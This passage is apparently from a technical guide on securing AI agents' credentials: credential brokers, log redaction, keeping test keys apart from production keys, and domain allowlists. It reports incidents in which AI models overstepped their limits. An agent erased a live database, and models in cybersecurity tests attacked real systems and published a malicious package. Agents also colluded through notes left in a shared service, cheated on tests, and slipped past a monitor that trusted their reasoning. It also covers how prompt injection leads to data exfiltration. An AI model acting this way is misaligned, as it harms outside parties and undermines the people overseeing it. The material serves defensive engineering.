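A company can also give the agent an identity token that works only at the company's proxy. 21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes a sandbox with a short-lived signed token that names its user, team and permitted key stores. A thief could use that token only through the proxy and only for those stores.

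A **credential broker** is a proxy that adds the real key to a request after it has left the agent. Anthropic suggests this design for deployments that need more protection than Claude Code's defaults. It suits agents that write and run their own code, because they can call a service without holding its key.

### A brokered request, step by step

Suppose a coding agent in a sandbox needs to read an issue on GitHub. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker that gives the agent a placeholder, such as the words `proxy-managed`, in place of the token. Following the sequence in Lens' *Credential Bindings*, the request would go like this:

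1. The agent's program sends an encrypted request for `api.github.com`, with the placeholder where the token would normally be.
2. The broker checks whether the agent may contact that address and which key belongs to it.
3. The broker answers in GitHub's place, using a certificate that it made itself, and decrypts the request.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real token.
5. It opens a second encrypted connection, this time to GitHub, and checks GitHub's own certificate.
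6. It forwards the request and passes the response back to the agent.

The broker has to decrypt the request because the token goes in the headers, which HTTPS encrypts. A proxy that only relays the connection can see which site the agent is contacting but can't change the request. The programs in the sandbox must also trust the broker's certificates, or they will refuse the connection at step 3. If decryption is off, Claude Code's version fails safely because GitHub receives the placeholder and rejects the login.

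Decrypting the agent's traffic lets the broker read everything the agent sends through it, so anyone who takes over the broker gets both the traffic and the keys. For some requests, replacing a placeholder with the real key is also not enough. Programs sign their requests to AWS with a secret key, and a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. Claude Code's proxy therefore signs such requests again with the real key, but it can't do this for some kinds, such as streaming uploads.

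The company should tie each key to the one service that needs it. If a Claude Code user doesn't list the destinations for a key, the proxy inserts the key in requests to every permitted site. Docker's experimental "custom secrets" replace the placeholder with the real key anywhere in a request, including the body, so an agent that quoted the placeholder in a public issue could publish the key. Docker's standard method writes the key only into the login header, and Docker recommends using it where possible.

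The broker also has to be out of the agent's reach. Varlock's *Sandboxing* warns that when its proxy runs as the same user on the same machine as the agent, it makes the keys harder to get but doesn't guarantee that the agent can't get them. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a broker that runs outside the sandbox.

These brokers handle web requests, but most database programs use other protocols. The support agent doesn't need a broker to access order data, because the MCP server already adds the database password itself. Running that server as a separate user, or on another machine, gives the company most of the benefit of a broker.

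Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that combines the two ideas. The model calls MCP tools through a proxy, which receives a token for the session, fetches the matching key from a store and calls the outside service. The program that runs the model never receives the key either. Anthropic chose this over relying on narrow keys because that would mean assuming a limit on what the model could do with a narrow key, and models keep improving.

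### What an agent can do with a key it cannot see

An agent can still use a hidden key through whatever holds it. SSH, a standard way to log in to remote machines, has worked like this for decades. Docker can let programs in a sandbox use an SSH key on the user's own machine. These programs can ask for a signature whenever they need to log in, but they can't read or copy the key. While the connection is open, they can do anything the key permits.

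If the support agent can't read the code host's key, an injected instruction can't make it leak the key to a stranger, who could otherwise use it for months. The instruction could still make the agent file 50 false bug reports through the issue server. If the server offered a deletion tool and the key permitted deletion, the agent could also delete a repository without seeing the key. Moving the key therefore doesn't reduce the need to limit its scope.

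A broker can limit access further by checking requests before it adds the key. Anthropic does this when Claude Code on the web sends code to GitHub. The sandbox holds only a limited credential. A proxy checks that credential, confirms that the agent is changing only its assigned branch, and then attaches the real token.

### Keys in logs and transcripts

Even a well-stored key can leak through logs. If a server puts its key in a URL, for example, every system that handles the request may log the key. The key should go in a header instead, and the server should leave that header out of its own logs.

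Agents also create session transcripts, which can contain keys. Claude Code saves these as plain text and keeps them for 30 days by default. Anthropic warns that they include the contents of any `.env` file a tool reads and any credential a command prints. If the support agent did the same and saved one transcript per ticket, the nightly run of 200 tickets alone would leave 6,000 transcripts on disk after 30 days. If an error message included the database password, each transcript could contain a copy.

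The company can shorten the retention period or turn transcripts off, although it may need some transcripts to investigate mistakes. Claude Code has a stripped-down mode for scripts that skips the automatic deletion, so a machine that runs Claude Code only in this mode could keep its transcripts indefinitely. Memory snapshots, which developers make to find bugs, can also contain keys, and neither the automatic deletion nor the manual purge removes the snapshots.

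It is better to stop the key from reaching the transcript. The MCP server knows its own secrets, so it can remove them from every result and log entry:

```python
def redact(text):
    for secret in loaded_secrets:
        text = text.replace(secret, "[removed]")
    return text
```

This catches exact copies, but not a key that a program has encoded or split across two lines. The server should also return a short, fixed error message to the agent instead of the full database error.

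A hosting company's records can also expose keys. In October 2026, an attacker broke into the system that builds customers' software at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that the attacker stole a credential meant only for completing builds, but an internal task scheduler also accepted it. The scheduler's history contained environment variables and secrets from earlier builds, and the attacker read some of them. The attacker also used other routes, and by the end of the attack had decrypted variables from up to about 100,000 workspaces.

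Railway believes that the attacker wanted keys for AI services. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* puts the unauthorised AI use at about $740,000. Even a customer whose own agents couldn't read its keys could have lost them in this breach. Keys that a build doesn't need should therefore stay out of its variables, and a spending limit on an AI key would cap the loss.

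### Replacing a key

For a planned key change, the company creates a new key, gives it to the server, checks that the server works and then revokes the old key. After a leak, it should revoke the old key first if it can tolerate a short outage. Either way, it should test that the old key no longer works, because creating a new one often leaves the old one valid. Datta (2026) gives this warning in *Railway's security incident* about database passwords at the hosting company Prisma, where even the `connection rotate` command isn't enough by itself.

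How quickly revocation takes effect depends on the credential. At Railway, an API token stops working as soon as it is deleted. If a user withdraws an application's OAuth access, its refresh token also stops working immediately, but an access token it already holds can keep working for up to another hour.

PostgreSQL checks a password only when a program connects, so a thief who is already connected can carry on after the password changes. The administrator should change it with the `\password` command, which keeps the new one out of the command history, and then close the role's open connections:

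```sql
SELECT pg_terminate_backend(pid)
  FROM pg_stat_activity
 WHERE usename = 'support_agent';
```

The order server will lose its connection too and has to log in again with the new password.

A broker or secret manager makes a key easier to replace because it is stored in one place, but copies in memory can delay the change. By default, Docker's broker keeps a key for 55 minutes after fetching it from a secret manager. If the company revokes the old key during that time, the agent's requests may fail until the broker fetches the new one. The company can set a shorter period or have the broker fetch the key for every request.

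## How are evaluation credentials kept apart from production ones, and what happens when they are not?

The nightly test on 200 recorded tickets should have its own keys, partly so that anyone reading the logs can tell test calls from real ones.

### Harm in both directions

A test run with production credentials can change live data or contact real people. If 30 of the recorded tickets report bugs and the agent files an issue for each, developers will find 30 old bug reports in their repository every morning. Refunds would cost more, because under the payment rule described earlier, a test that started after midnight could pay out the day's whole $500 allowance before the first customer wrote in. Every real refund would then have to wait for approval.

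Live data can also make test results wrong. When the company recorded the ticket about order 4417, the right answer was "shipped". The parcel has since arrived, so an agent that reads the live database will answer "delivered", and the scoring program will mark it wrong. If the agent handles 180 of the 200 tickets correctly and this happens on 12 of those 180, its score falls from 90% to 84% even though nobody changed the agent. Records left by earlier tests have a similar effect. If the agent searches for an existing bug report on the first night, finds none and files one, it will find its own report on the second night and file nothing.

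Scores can also be too high. CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at the US standards agency NIST, searched its old transcripts and found several cases in which models had used their tools to cheat on coding and cybersecurity tests. A support agent tested on recorded tickets could do the same if it had access to the live ticketing system, by looking up the reply an employee sent.

### Four degrees of separation

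The company can use one key for both production and tests, create a second key in the same account, or open a separate account for tests with its own data, such as a test copy of the order database. If it opens a separate account, it can also put the tests on a separate network.

| | Same key | Second key, same account | Separate account | Separate account and network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the log distinguish tests from real work? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
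| Can the company cut off the tests alone? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the test key change live data? | Yes | Yes, unless it is read-only | No | No |
| Can the test key read live data? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Would a stray production key work in the test? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the agent reach strangers' systems? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if the network blocks them |

Making the second key read-only prevents most damage, but then the company can't test whether the agent files issues correctly.

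Some services provide a test mode that serves as a separate account. Payment services such as Stripe issue test-mode keys for simulating payments and refunds without moving money. A company using these keys still has to check how its own systems respond, because a simulated refund could trigger a program that emails a real customer.

A separate account doesn't help if the agent gets a production key some other way. At PocketOS, an agent working in staging found a token that also worked on production. A separate network would make such a key useless from the test machine. This works well for a company's own database but less well for a service that has one address for everybody. GitHub's API, for example, has the same address for test and real repositories, so a network that lets the agent reach one lets it reach both.

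In the formula R = T ∩ K ∩ N, a separate account takes production out of K and a separate network takes it out of N. If each limit failed on 1% of nights and the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 night in 10,000. In a small company the failures probably aren't independent, because an employee in a hurry might copy the whole production configuration to the test machine, including the password and the network rules. It is safer to set the two limits in different places, for example the key in the test program and the network rule at the cloud provider.

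### A production database used as a disposable one

In July 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 5 erased the live database of a small web project. The original account is a Reddit post by a user called Alone_Ad_3375, which AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* quotes and dates to 28 July. The developer wrote that they tried Claude Code and it wiped the whole database within 10 minutes, which weaker models had never done on the same project.

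Antipov (2026) writes in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that the developer connected the agent directly to the production database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing structural changes. To plan a change, Prisma emptied a disposable "shadow" database and then replayed the project's earlier changes in it. The agent gave Prisma the production database's address as the address of the shadow database.

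Prisma reset all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated list of changes. The project lost its user records and reviews, along with almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the outdated list didn't include them. The agent detected the damage and reported it to the developer, who recovered most of the content from backups and other sources.

It is unclear whether the agent mistook the production database for a test one or put its address in the wrong place. The story comes from a single pseudonymous developer, but the tool's behaviour is well documented. Madden (2026), writing for Prisma in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, confirms that older versions wiped the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma's documentation could only warn users not to enter the same address twice.

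Madden calls such losses failures of the tool, and Prisma 8 plans changes without a shadow database. Antipov puts more weight on the access the developer had granted. Madden's criticism of the old design is fair, even though Madden has a new version to promote, because the old design had no way to recognise a live database. Access still seems the more important cause, since Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the production keys from opening its own connection. If the agent had known only the address of a test copy, the same mistake would have emptied that copy instead of the live database.

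A person can make the same mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when the agent began to destroy the live site, including a database with years of course data. A setup error on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which parts were real and which were duplicates it could delete. Grigorev had approved the command, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and deleting the database also deleted the snapshots meant for restoring it. The data survived because AWS had kept a hidden copy. Blocking dangerous commands would be a weak fix, because a capable agent can often do the same thing another way. Rootly recommends giving an agent in development no path to production.

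### Tests that reached the open internet

The most serious published cases come from cybersecurity tests, in which AI companies measure how well a model can break into practice systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. In six of them, a Claude model broke into the real systems of outside organisations.

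The six runs made up three incidents, all in exercises involving the contractor Irregular. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

| Model | How the exercise met the real world | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | The fictional target shared its name with a real website | The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data |
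| Claude Mythos 5 | A document in the exercise named a software package that didn't exist | The model published a malicious package under that name, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour |
| An internal research model | The model couldn't reach its fictional target and looked elsewhere | It broke into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. The earliest incident was in April, so an open connection had gone undetected for about three months.

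Anthropic revised this account in September. While collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic found runs with internet access that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged and found no other case as severe.

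The update also withdrew Anthropic's July claim that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. It tested this on Mythos 5 by restarting the model partway through the incident with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped.

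Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, and it went ahead much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack. A clearer prompt would therefore probably have helped with Opus 4.7, but done little for the other model. A closed network would have stopped both, and Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred with the isolation it had intended.

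Monitoring has a similar weakness if the monitor reads the agent's own explanations. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour in later tests.

### Causes and repairs

Anthropic says the incidents happened partly because neither company had verified every route to the internet before the tests began, and nobody was watching the logs as the tests ran. The prompt also didn't limit where the model could look for its target. Anthropic writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

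It now asks partners that run such tests to follow several rules, and follows them itself:

- The test environment has no internet access by default. It can connect only to the model's own API, and the keys for that stay outside.
- Someone verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tested model first tries to escape, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
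- Someone confirms that the task is solvable, because agents often look for other routes when the intended target is offline.
- A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise watches each run, and ends it if the model exceeds them.

Prompts should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still applies if someone has left the connection open. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and a model that discovered this would have reason to doubt the rest of the prompt.

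On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests, in much the same circumstances. The models had been told they had no internet access, a fictional target's name matched a real domain, and a model exploited the real website. It also found and used credentials for running that site.

These disclosures shouldn't count as independent evidence of how often AI companies make such mistakes. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says they all concern the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario. The shared company name fits that account, but Anthropic describes a different scenario in each of its incidents, which had the open connection in common.

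Irregular had checked the fictional name when it built the scenario, but the real domain was obscure and the check missed it. Irregular now plans to repeat the check before each run, since new domains are constantly being registered. Repeating the check wouldn't have prevented the Mythos 5 incident, because a made-up name is safe only if nobody else can claim it. The package in that exercise didn't exist, so a search would have found no conflict, and the model could publish one because the name was still available.

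According to Irregular, the incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Failures this rare are hard to find through trial runs. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a night of 200 runs would have a 2% chance of including one, while a year of 73,000 runs would include about seven. The support agent's task doesn't involve breaking into anything, so its rate should be far lower. A week of clean runs is therefore weak evidence that the tests are isolated, and it makes more sense to check the isolation directly.

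### One key shared by many runs

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident began in an environment that was supposed to be closed. Agents there sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal service that supplied copies of public packages. Many runs shared the same credential for this service.

OpenAI found that the agents had been leaving notes for one another in this service. In May 2026, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it, and agents in other runs later found notes like this and added their own. The shared credential let them write to the service, so they didn't have to break in. Over time they used the notes to exchange commands and credentials.

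This weakens a test even if nothing escapes, because once an agent reads another's notes, its result no longer shows what it can do alone. As with any shared key, it is also hard to tell from the log which run wrote a note.

Agents also reached the internet by exploiting flaws in the package service. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect directly, but they allowed connections to the service, which had outside access. Allowing an agent to contact an internal service can therefore give it access to everything that service can reach.

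On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, and on 7 July it restarted the cybersecurity tests. But the next day, agents found another way to leave notes in the service and also reached the internet. OpenAI has since put two independent layers of network control around risky runs, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of machines. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that those runs can still contact.

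For the support agent, a shared store could be a test repository or a folder of downloaded pages. If all 200 runs can read and write it, each run can pass information to the 199 others, which makes 200 × 199 = 39,800 routes. Separate keys would show which run wrote what, but they wouldn't close any of these routes. To close them, the company has to make the store read-only or give each run its own.

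### Keys and data for the nightly run

The support agent can do most of its nightly work without a key to any outside service except the AI provider:

| Server or service | In production | In the nightly run |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Token for one repository | A stand-in that records each issue; no key |
| Orders | Database role that can read one view | A new role and database for each ticket |
| Suppliers' documentation | Suppliers' websites | Saved copies of the pages; no internet access |
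| Refunds, if the company adds them | Restricted live key | Restricted test-mode key |
| AI provider | Production key | Separate key with its own spending limit |

The stand-in is a small MCP server with the same two tools as the real issue server. It writes each new issue to a file for the current run, and the scoring program reads the file afterwards. The separate key for the AI provider keeps a test stuck in a loop from spending the money meant for customers' tickets.

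For orders, the company runs a test database server on a different machine from production. It prepares one database, `eval_seed`, with the made-up orders that the 200 tickets require. The harness, the program that runs the evaluation, then copies it for each ticket. For ticket 142, the commands would be:

```sql
CREATE DATABASE eval_0142 TEMPLATE eval_seed;
REVOKE CONNECT ON DATABASE eval_0142 FROM PUBLIC;

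CREATE ROLE eval_0142 LOGIN IN ROLE support_agent
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-06 06:00+00';
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE eval_0142 TO eval_0142;
```

The `REVOKE` line is necessary because PostgreSQL by default lets every role connect to a new database. The new role inherits the permissions of `support_agent`, which should be the same on the test server as in production. The harness sets a random password, gives it to the order server for that one ticket, and deletes the role and the database afterwards. If the deletion fails, the password still expires at six in the morning.

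Giving the test role the same permissions as the production role is as important as using a separate account for it. If the test role could read the whole `orders` table, the agent might pass every test and then fail in production, where it can read only four columns. The company should create both roles from the same file, so that any change applies to both.

Seeded data, meaning records the company writes for the test, keeps the right answers fixed. Order 4417 is always on its way, and the harness gives the agent the date of the customer's message. The company should also replace real customers' details in the tickets, including the names and phone numbers people type in the text itself. An automatic search will miss some of these, so someone should read all 200 tickets once.

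It also helps to put a distinctive made-up value in each copy, such as a customer called "Seed 0142". If that name turns up in the production database or in the transcript of ticket 87, data has left the copy it belongs to. A search for these names takes seconds and can run every morning.

### Names that nobody else can own

Test data contains email addresses and links, and an agent may use them. A made-up customer's email address may use a domain that somebody already owns or later registers. Eastlake and Panitz (1999), in *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, set aside four endings that nobody can register, `.test`, `.example`, `.invalid` and `.localhost`, and noted that `example.com`, `example.net` and `example.org` were also reserved. They warned that test software can escape and run on the real internet. Cheshire and Krochmal (2013), in *Special-Use Domain Names*, set up a registry for such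 names.

The company can therefore give the customer on ticket 142 the address `customer@shop-0142.test`. If a mistake lets the agent send a message to the outside world, no stranger will receive it. The company can point `.test` names at its own stand-in servers, so it can use them for links that should work inside the test network. To test how the agent handles a broken link, it can use a name ending in `.invalid`.

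Reserved endings protect only domain names. Nobody has reserved usernames on code hosts or package names on public registries for testing, so the company has to register any such name itself before using it. Some software also refuses addresses that end in `.test`, and a model may infer from the ending that it is in a test. If either matters, the company can buy an ordinary domain and renew it for as long as the test data refers to it.

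### A harness that refuses to start

All of these arrangements can break when someone edits a settings file. The harness should therefore check them every night and refuse to run if any check fails:

```python
def check_before_start(db, test_hosts, production_hosts):
    if db.environment() != "evaluation":
        raise SystemExit("not the evaluation database")
    for host, port in test_hosts:
        if not can_connect(host, port):
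            raise SystemExit("test service down: " + host)
    for host, port in production_hosts:
        if can_connect(host, port):
            raise SystemExit("production reachable: " + host)
```

The function `db.environment()` reads a one-row table in which the company has written either "evaluation" or "production". Prisma 8 similarly stores a marker in every database to record the current version of its structure, and a planned change won't run unless the marker matches the expected version. Madden notes that this catches a wrong address before anything changes. If someone copies the production database to the test server, the support agent's "production" marker is copied too, so the harness won't run on real customers' data until someone has cleaned the copy and changed the marker.

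The check on test services is there because Anthropic observed that agents look for other routes when their target is offline. It also keeps the run from producing 200 useless scores, since the agent can't complete its task if the test order server is down.

The last check tries to connect to each production machine without logging in. It has to run wherever the agent's tools run, which may not be where the harness runs. A check from inside the agent's sandbox doesn't test what the order server, which holds the database password, can reach. The company should run the check from both the sandbox and the order server, and through any proxy that either uses.

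The check can also pass when access to production isn't blocked, because a connection will fail if someone misspells a production address or the production database is down. The company can guard against this by trying the same list of connections from a production machine, where they should all succeed.

If a service uses the same address for all users, the harness can test the key instead. It uses each test key to request something harmless from production, such as the name of a private repository, and stops if the service returns it.

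US agencies give similar advice for more dangerous systems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. One is to verify and strengthen containment before resuming work after an incident. Anthropic's rule of checking before every evaluation is stricter, but it adds little work for a small company because a program does the checking.

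### Realism and isolation

An isolated test is less like real work. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical in cybersecurity tests, because real attackers use the internet and a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it is. CyberScoop's *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports this argument but notes that the company gave few details of what it had fixed.

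The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left internet access on in a July 2026 test so that agents could download tools, and the prompt listed the practice networks they could attack. OpenAI reports that AISI identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of those two, the model used a GitHub token that another company's agent had left publicly exposed. AISI thinks the events may have happened partly because it never told the agents how they could and couldn't use the internet. It noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour.

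Even a careful institution with monitoring in place took three days to notice. Anthropic accepts that some tests may need the internet, but for unreleased models, it works with outside testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its limits. That seems a reasonable condition, but a three-person company with nobody monitoring its runs overnight can't meet it.

Live access is also much less useful for testing the support agent. Its tickets are old, so saved copies of suppliers' pages are closer to what the agent would have seen at the time than today's pages are. The company does lose the chance to see how the agent copes with slow websites and unexpected errors from the code host, but it can simulate some of these problems, for example by having the stand-in refuse every twentieth call.

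A model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and ran newer models in it. These models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about what the results mean for the real world. A company can reduce this problem by using the same prompt in tests and in production. A rule such as "contact only the suppliers' websites" works in both.

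Some faults will appear only in production, such as an expired token or a missing permission. To catch them, the company can keep a dummy customer with a few orders in the live database and a private repository for test issues. Once a week, during working hours, an employee can send five tickets from that customer and watch the agent answer them with its production keys. The gateway's rule for order lookups limits the agent to the dummy customer's orders, so the worst likely result is a wrong answer sent to the company rather than to a real customer.

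## How does a domain allowlist work, and what does it fail to stop?

The nightly test uses saved copies of suppliers' pages, but in production the documentation server has to fetch the live pages from the web. A domain allowlist can limit the server to the suppliers' sites. But an agent's requests can start in several places, and the list applies only to those that pass through the program enforcing it.

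### Where requests start

Coding agents often run shell commands in a sandbox, which may have its own allowlist of domains those commands can contact. But Claude Code, for example, runs local MCP servers outside its sandbox, so the sandbox's allowlist doesn't limit them. According to Anthropic, it doesn't limit the agent's built-in tool for fetching web pages either. GitHub's firewall for its Copilot coding agent similarly covers only programs that the agent starts through its shell tool, so it doesn't limit MCP servers or the setup steps that run before the agent starts.

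A remote MCP server sends its requests from someone else's network, where the company can't install a filter. Suppose a vendor hosted the documentation server at `fetch.vendor.example`. Even if the company's allowlist contained only that domain, the agent could still have the server fetch any page on the internet. The company's firewall would record only an encrypted connection to the vendor.

| Where the request starts | Does the sandbox's list apply? | What can limit the request |
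|---|---|---|
| A shell command in the agent's sandbox | Yes | The sandbox's list |
| A local MCP server | Often not | A container or firewall around the server |
| A remote MCP server | No | Settings that the server's operator offers |

Some operators offer such settings. AWS's *Domain and publish date filters for Web Search on AgentCore* describes a hosted search tool with a filter that lets developers choose the permitted domains for each call. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, Codex takes web search results from an index OpenAI maintains, so a search doesn't fetch live pages. If a remote server has no suitable setting, the company can run a similar server itself.

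The company can run local servers in containers whose only route to the internet is a proxy it controls. GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* takes this approach for agents that use MCP servers. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) found that only some of the agents it examined had even basic network filtering, so it is worth checking what filtering a product has before relying on it.

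### One web request, stage by stage

Suppose the documentation server fetches `https://docs.pumps.example/manuals/p200`, a pump supplier's manual. The request has four stages:

1. The server sends the name `docs.pumps.example` to a resolver, which looks up names in the Domain Name System (DNS) and returns an IP address such as 203.0.113.10.
2. The server opens a connection to that address on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.
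3. The two machines perform a TLS handshake, which sets up the encryption. The first message normally includes the site's name in readable form, because one machine may host many sites.
4. The server sends the encrypted HTTP request. It contains a method, such as GET to read a page or POST to submit data, and the path `/manuals/p200`, along with headers and sometimes a body.

A filter has different information at each stage:

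| Stage | What a filter can read | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | The name | Answer only for listed names |
| Connection | The IP address and port | Block private addresses and every port except 443 |
| TLS handshake | The site's name, as the program gives it | Allow only listed names |
| HTTP request, after decryption | Method, path, headers and body | Allow only GET requests under `/manuals/` |

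Rules based only on IP addresses are hard to maintain. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) notes that outside services are known by name and their addresses change. A firewall that reads the name in the handshake avoids this problem, but it must first let the connection open. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* warns against a stricter setting that drops the first packets, because the firewall then never receives the name.

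The company can filter at a DNS resolver, a firewall or a proxy:

| | DNS resolver | Firewall that reads site names | Proxy without decryption | Proxy with decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it restrict paths and methods? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Does it stop connections to a bare IP address? | No | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Does it stop data leaving in name lookups? | Yes | Only if lookups pass through it | Yes, if programs have no other resolver | Yes, if programs have no other resolver |
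| What do programs have to do? | Use the resolver | Nothing | Use the proxy | Use the proxy and trust its certificate |

A proxy works best if the program has no other route to the network, as in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux. Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database drivers, then can't connect even to a permitted host. This failure is safe, but it makes a web proxy unsuitable for the order server. A firewall rule that permits only the database's address and port is enough there.

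The program being filtered supplies the name in the handshake. Anthropic and AWS warn that a program may be able to present a permitted name and reach a different site. A proxy that decrypts the request can check that the name inside matches the one in the handshake. Researchers have also published flaws in several vendors' sandboxes that let programs bypass the network limits, so the company should install updates promptly.

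### Why the resolver should answer only for listed names

A name lookup can carry data out even if no connection follows. If a resolver doesn't already have the answer, it sends the query on to name servers that the domain's owner may control. A made-up name under that domain could contain a customer's details, which the owner could read in the query. A DNS name can have up to 253 characters, which is enough for a postal address.

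A strict firewall doesn't necessarily prevent this. According to AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration*, lookups through AWS's standard resolver don't pass through its network firewall. AWS sells a DNS firewall that can block lookups of any name not on a list, and suggests turning it on before building the larger controls. A company using it also has to block queries to other resolvers on the internet, since a program could use one of those instead.

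A program that sends all its requests through a proxy doesn't need a resolver, because the proxy looks up names for it. The proxy has to check the allowlist before it looks up a name, as Claude Code's does, because the lookup itself could leak data even if the proxy then refused the request.

The wildcard `*.pumps.example` leaves a small gap, because the resolver will forward a query for any made-up name under that domain. Normally only the supplier or its DNS provider would receive the query.

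### How rules match names

Products give different meanings to the same entry. This table shows whether each entry permits the supplier's main site and its documentation site:

| Product | Entry | `pumps.example` | `docs.pumps.example` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | `pumps.example` | Yes | No |
| Codex | `*.pumps.example` | No | Yes |
| Codex | `**.pumps.example` | Yes | Yes |
| GitHub Copilot | `pumps.example` | Yes | Yes |
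| AWS Network Firewall | `.pumps.example` | Yes | Yes |

Copying a list from Codex to Copilot could therefore open every subdomain of every entry. None of these entries should match `notpumps.example`, which belongs to somebody else, but a homemade filter that checks only whether a name ends in `pumps.example` would let it through.

Wildcards also need limits. OpenShell, a sandbox for agents, accepts a wildcard only in the first part of a hostname and rejects `*.com`, according to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a sandbox that doesn't allow wildcards in hostnames. The sandbox looks up each hostname once at the start and keeps using that address. This prevents the name from pointing somewhere else later, but a long-running program could lose access to a site that changes its address.

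In Claude Code, an allowlist entry without a port permits every port on that host, so `docs.pumps.example:443` is narrower than `docs.pumps.example`.

Redirects need the same checks as the original request. A supplier may move a manual to `cdn.pumps.example` and leave a redirect at the old address. If the filter checked only the first address, a redirect from any permitted page could take the server to a domain that isn't on the list. The Model Context Protocol suggests that clients consider turning off automatic redirects. The server then gets an error when the manual moves, and someone can decide whether to add the new domain to the list.

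A page can also load files from other domains without redirecting. AWS found that some pages on its documentation site need files from two other domains to display properly. The support agent needs only the text, so the company can probably leave domains that supply images and scripts off the allowlist.

### Private addresses and the cloud metadata address

A documentation server inside the company's network can reach machines that an outsider can't. If an injected instruction makes it fetch an internal address, it becomes a confused deputy. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes this problem and recommends blocking internal destinations unless there is a clear need to reach them.

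| Address range | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8 | Programs on the same machine |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16 | Machines on a private network |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Special local services, including the cloud metadata address |

The number after each slash sets the size of the range. For example, 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address that starts with 10. IPv6, the newer addressing system, has equivalent ranges that also need blocking.

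Programs on a cloud machine usually request the machine's temporary credentials from the metadata address, 169.254.169.254. If the documentation server could fetch that address, it might return the credentials to the model as it would a supplier's manual.

Besides blocking these addresses as text, the filter has to check the address each name resolves to, because anyone who controls a domain can point its name at a private address. Codex blocks a listed name if it resolves to any local or private address. Claude Code blocks names that resolve only to the same machine or to the range containing the metadata address, but it allows private networks such as 10.0.0.0/8. That suits an employee who needs an internal site, but it is too permissive for the documentation server.

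A name can also change its address between the check and the connection. OpenAI says that Codex's check reduces this risk without eliminating it, and that a complete fix requires connecting to the same address that passed the check. A careful proxy would handle each request like this:

1. Refuse anything except HTTPS on port 443.
2. Refuse bare IP addresses, and refuse names that aren't on the list.
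3. Look up the name, and refuse it if any of its addresses is local or private.
4. Connect to an address that passed the check, without looking up the name again.
5. Decrypt the request and check that its hostname, method and path match a rule.
6. Treat every redirect as a new request.

Model Context Protocol advises against writing the address check by hand, since an IP address can be written in several forms that simple code misses. It suggests using an existing proxy such as Smokescreen.

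### Permitted sites that strangers can write to

*Silent Egress* (2026) tested whether an instruction hidden in web content could make an agent send data to an attacker's site. When the prompt included both a security rule and tags marking outside content as untrusted, 56.7% of attacks still succeeded. With a domain allowlist, the agent tried to send the data in every run, but the allowlist blocked every attempt.

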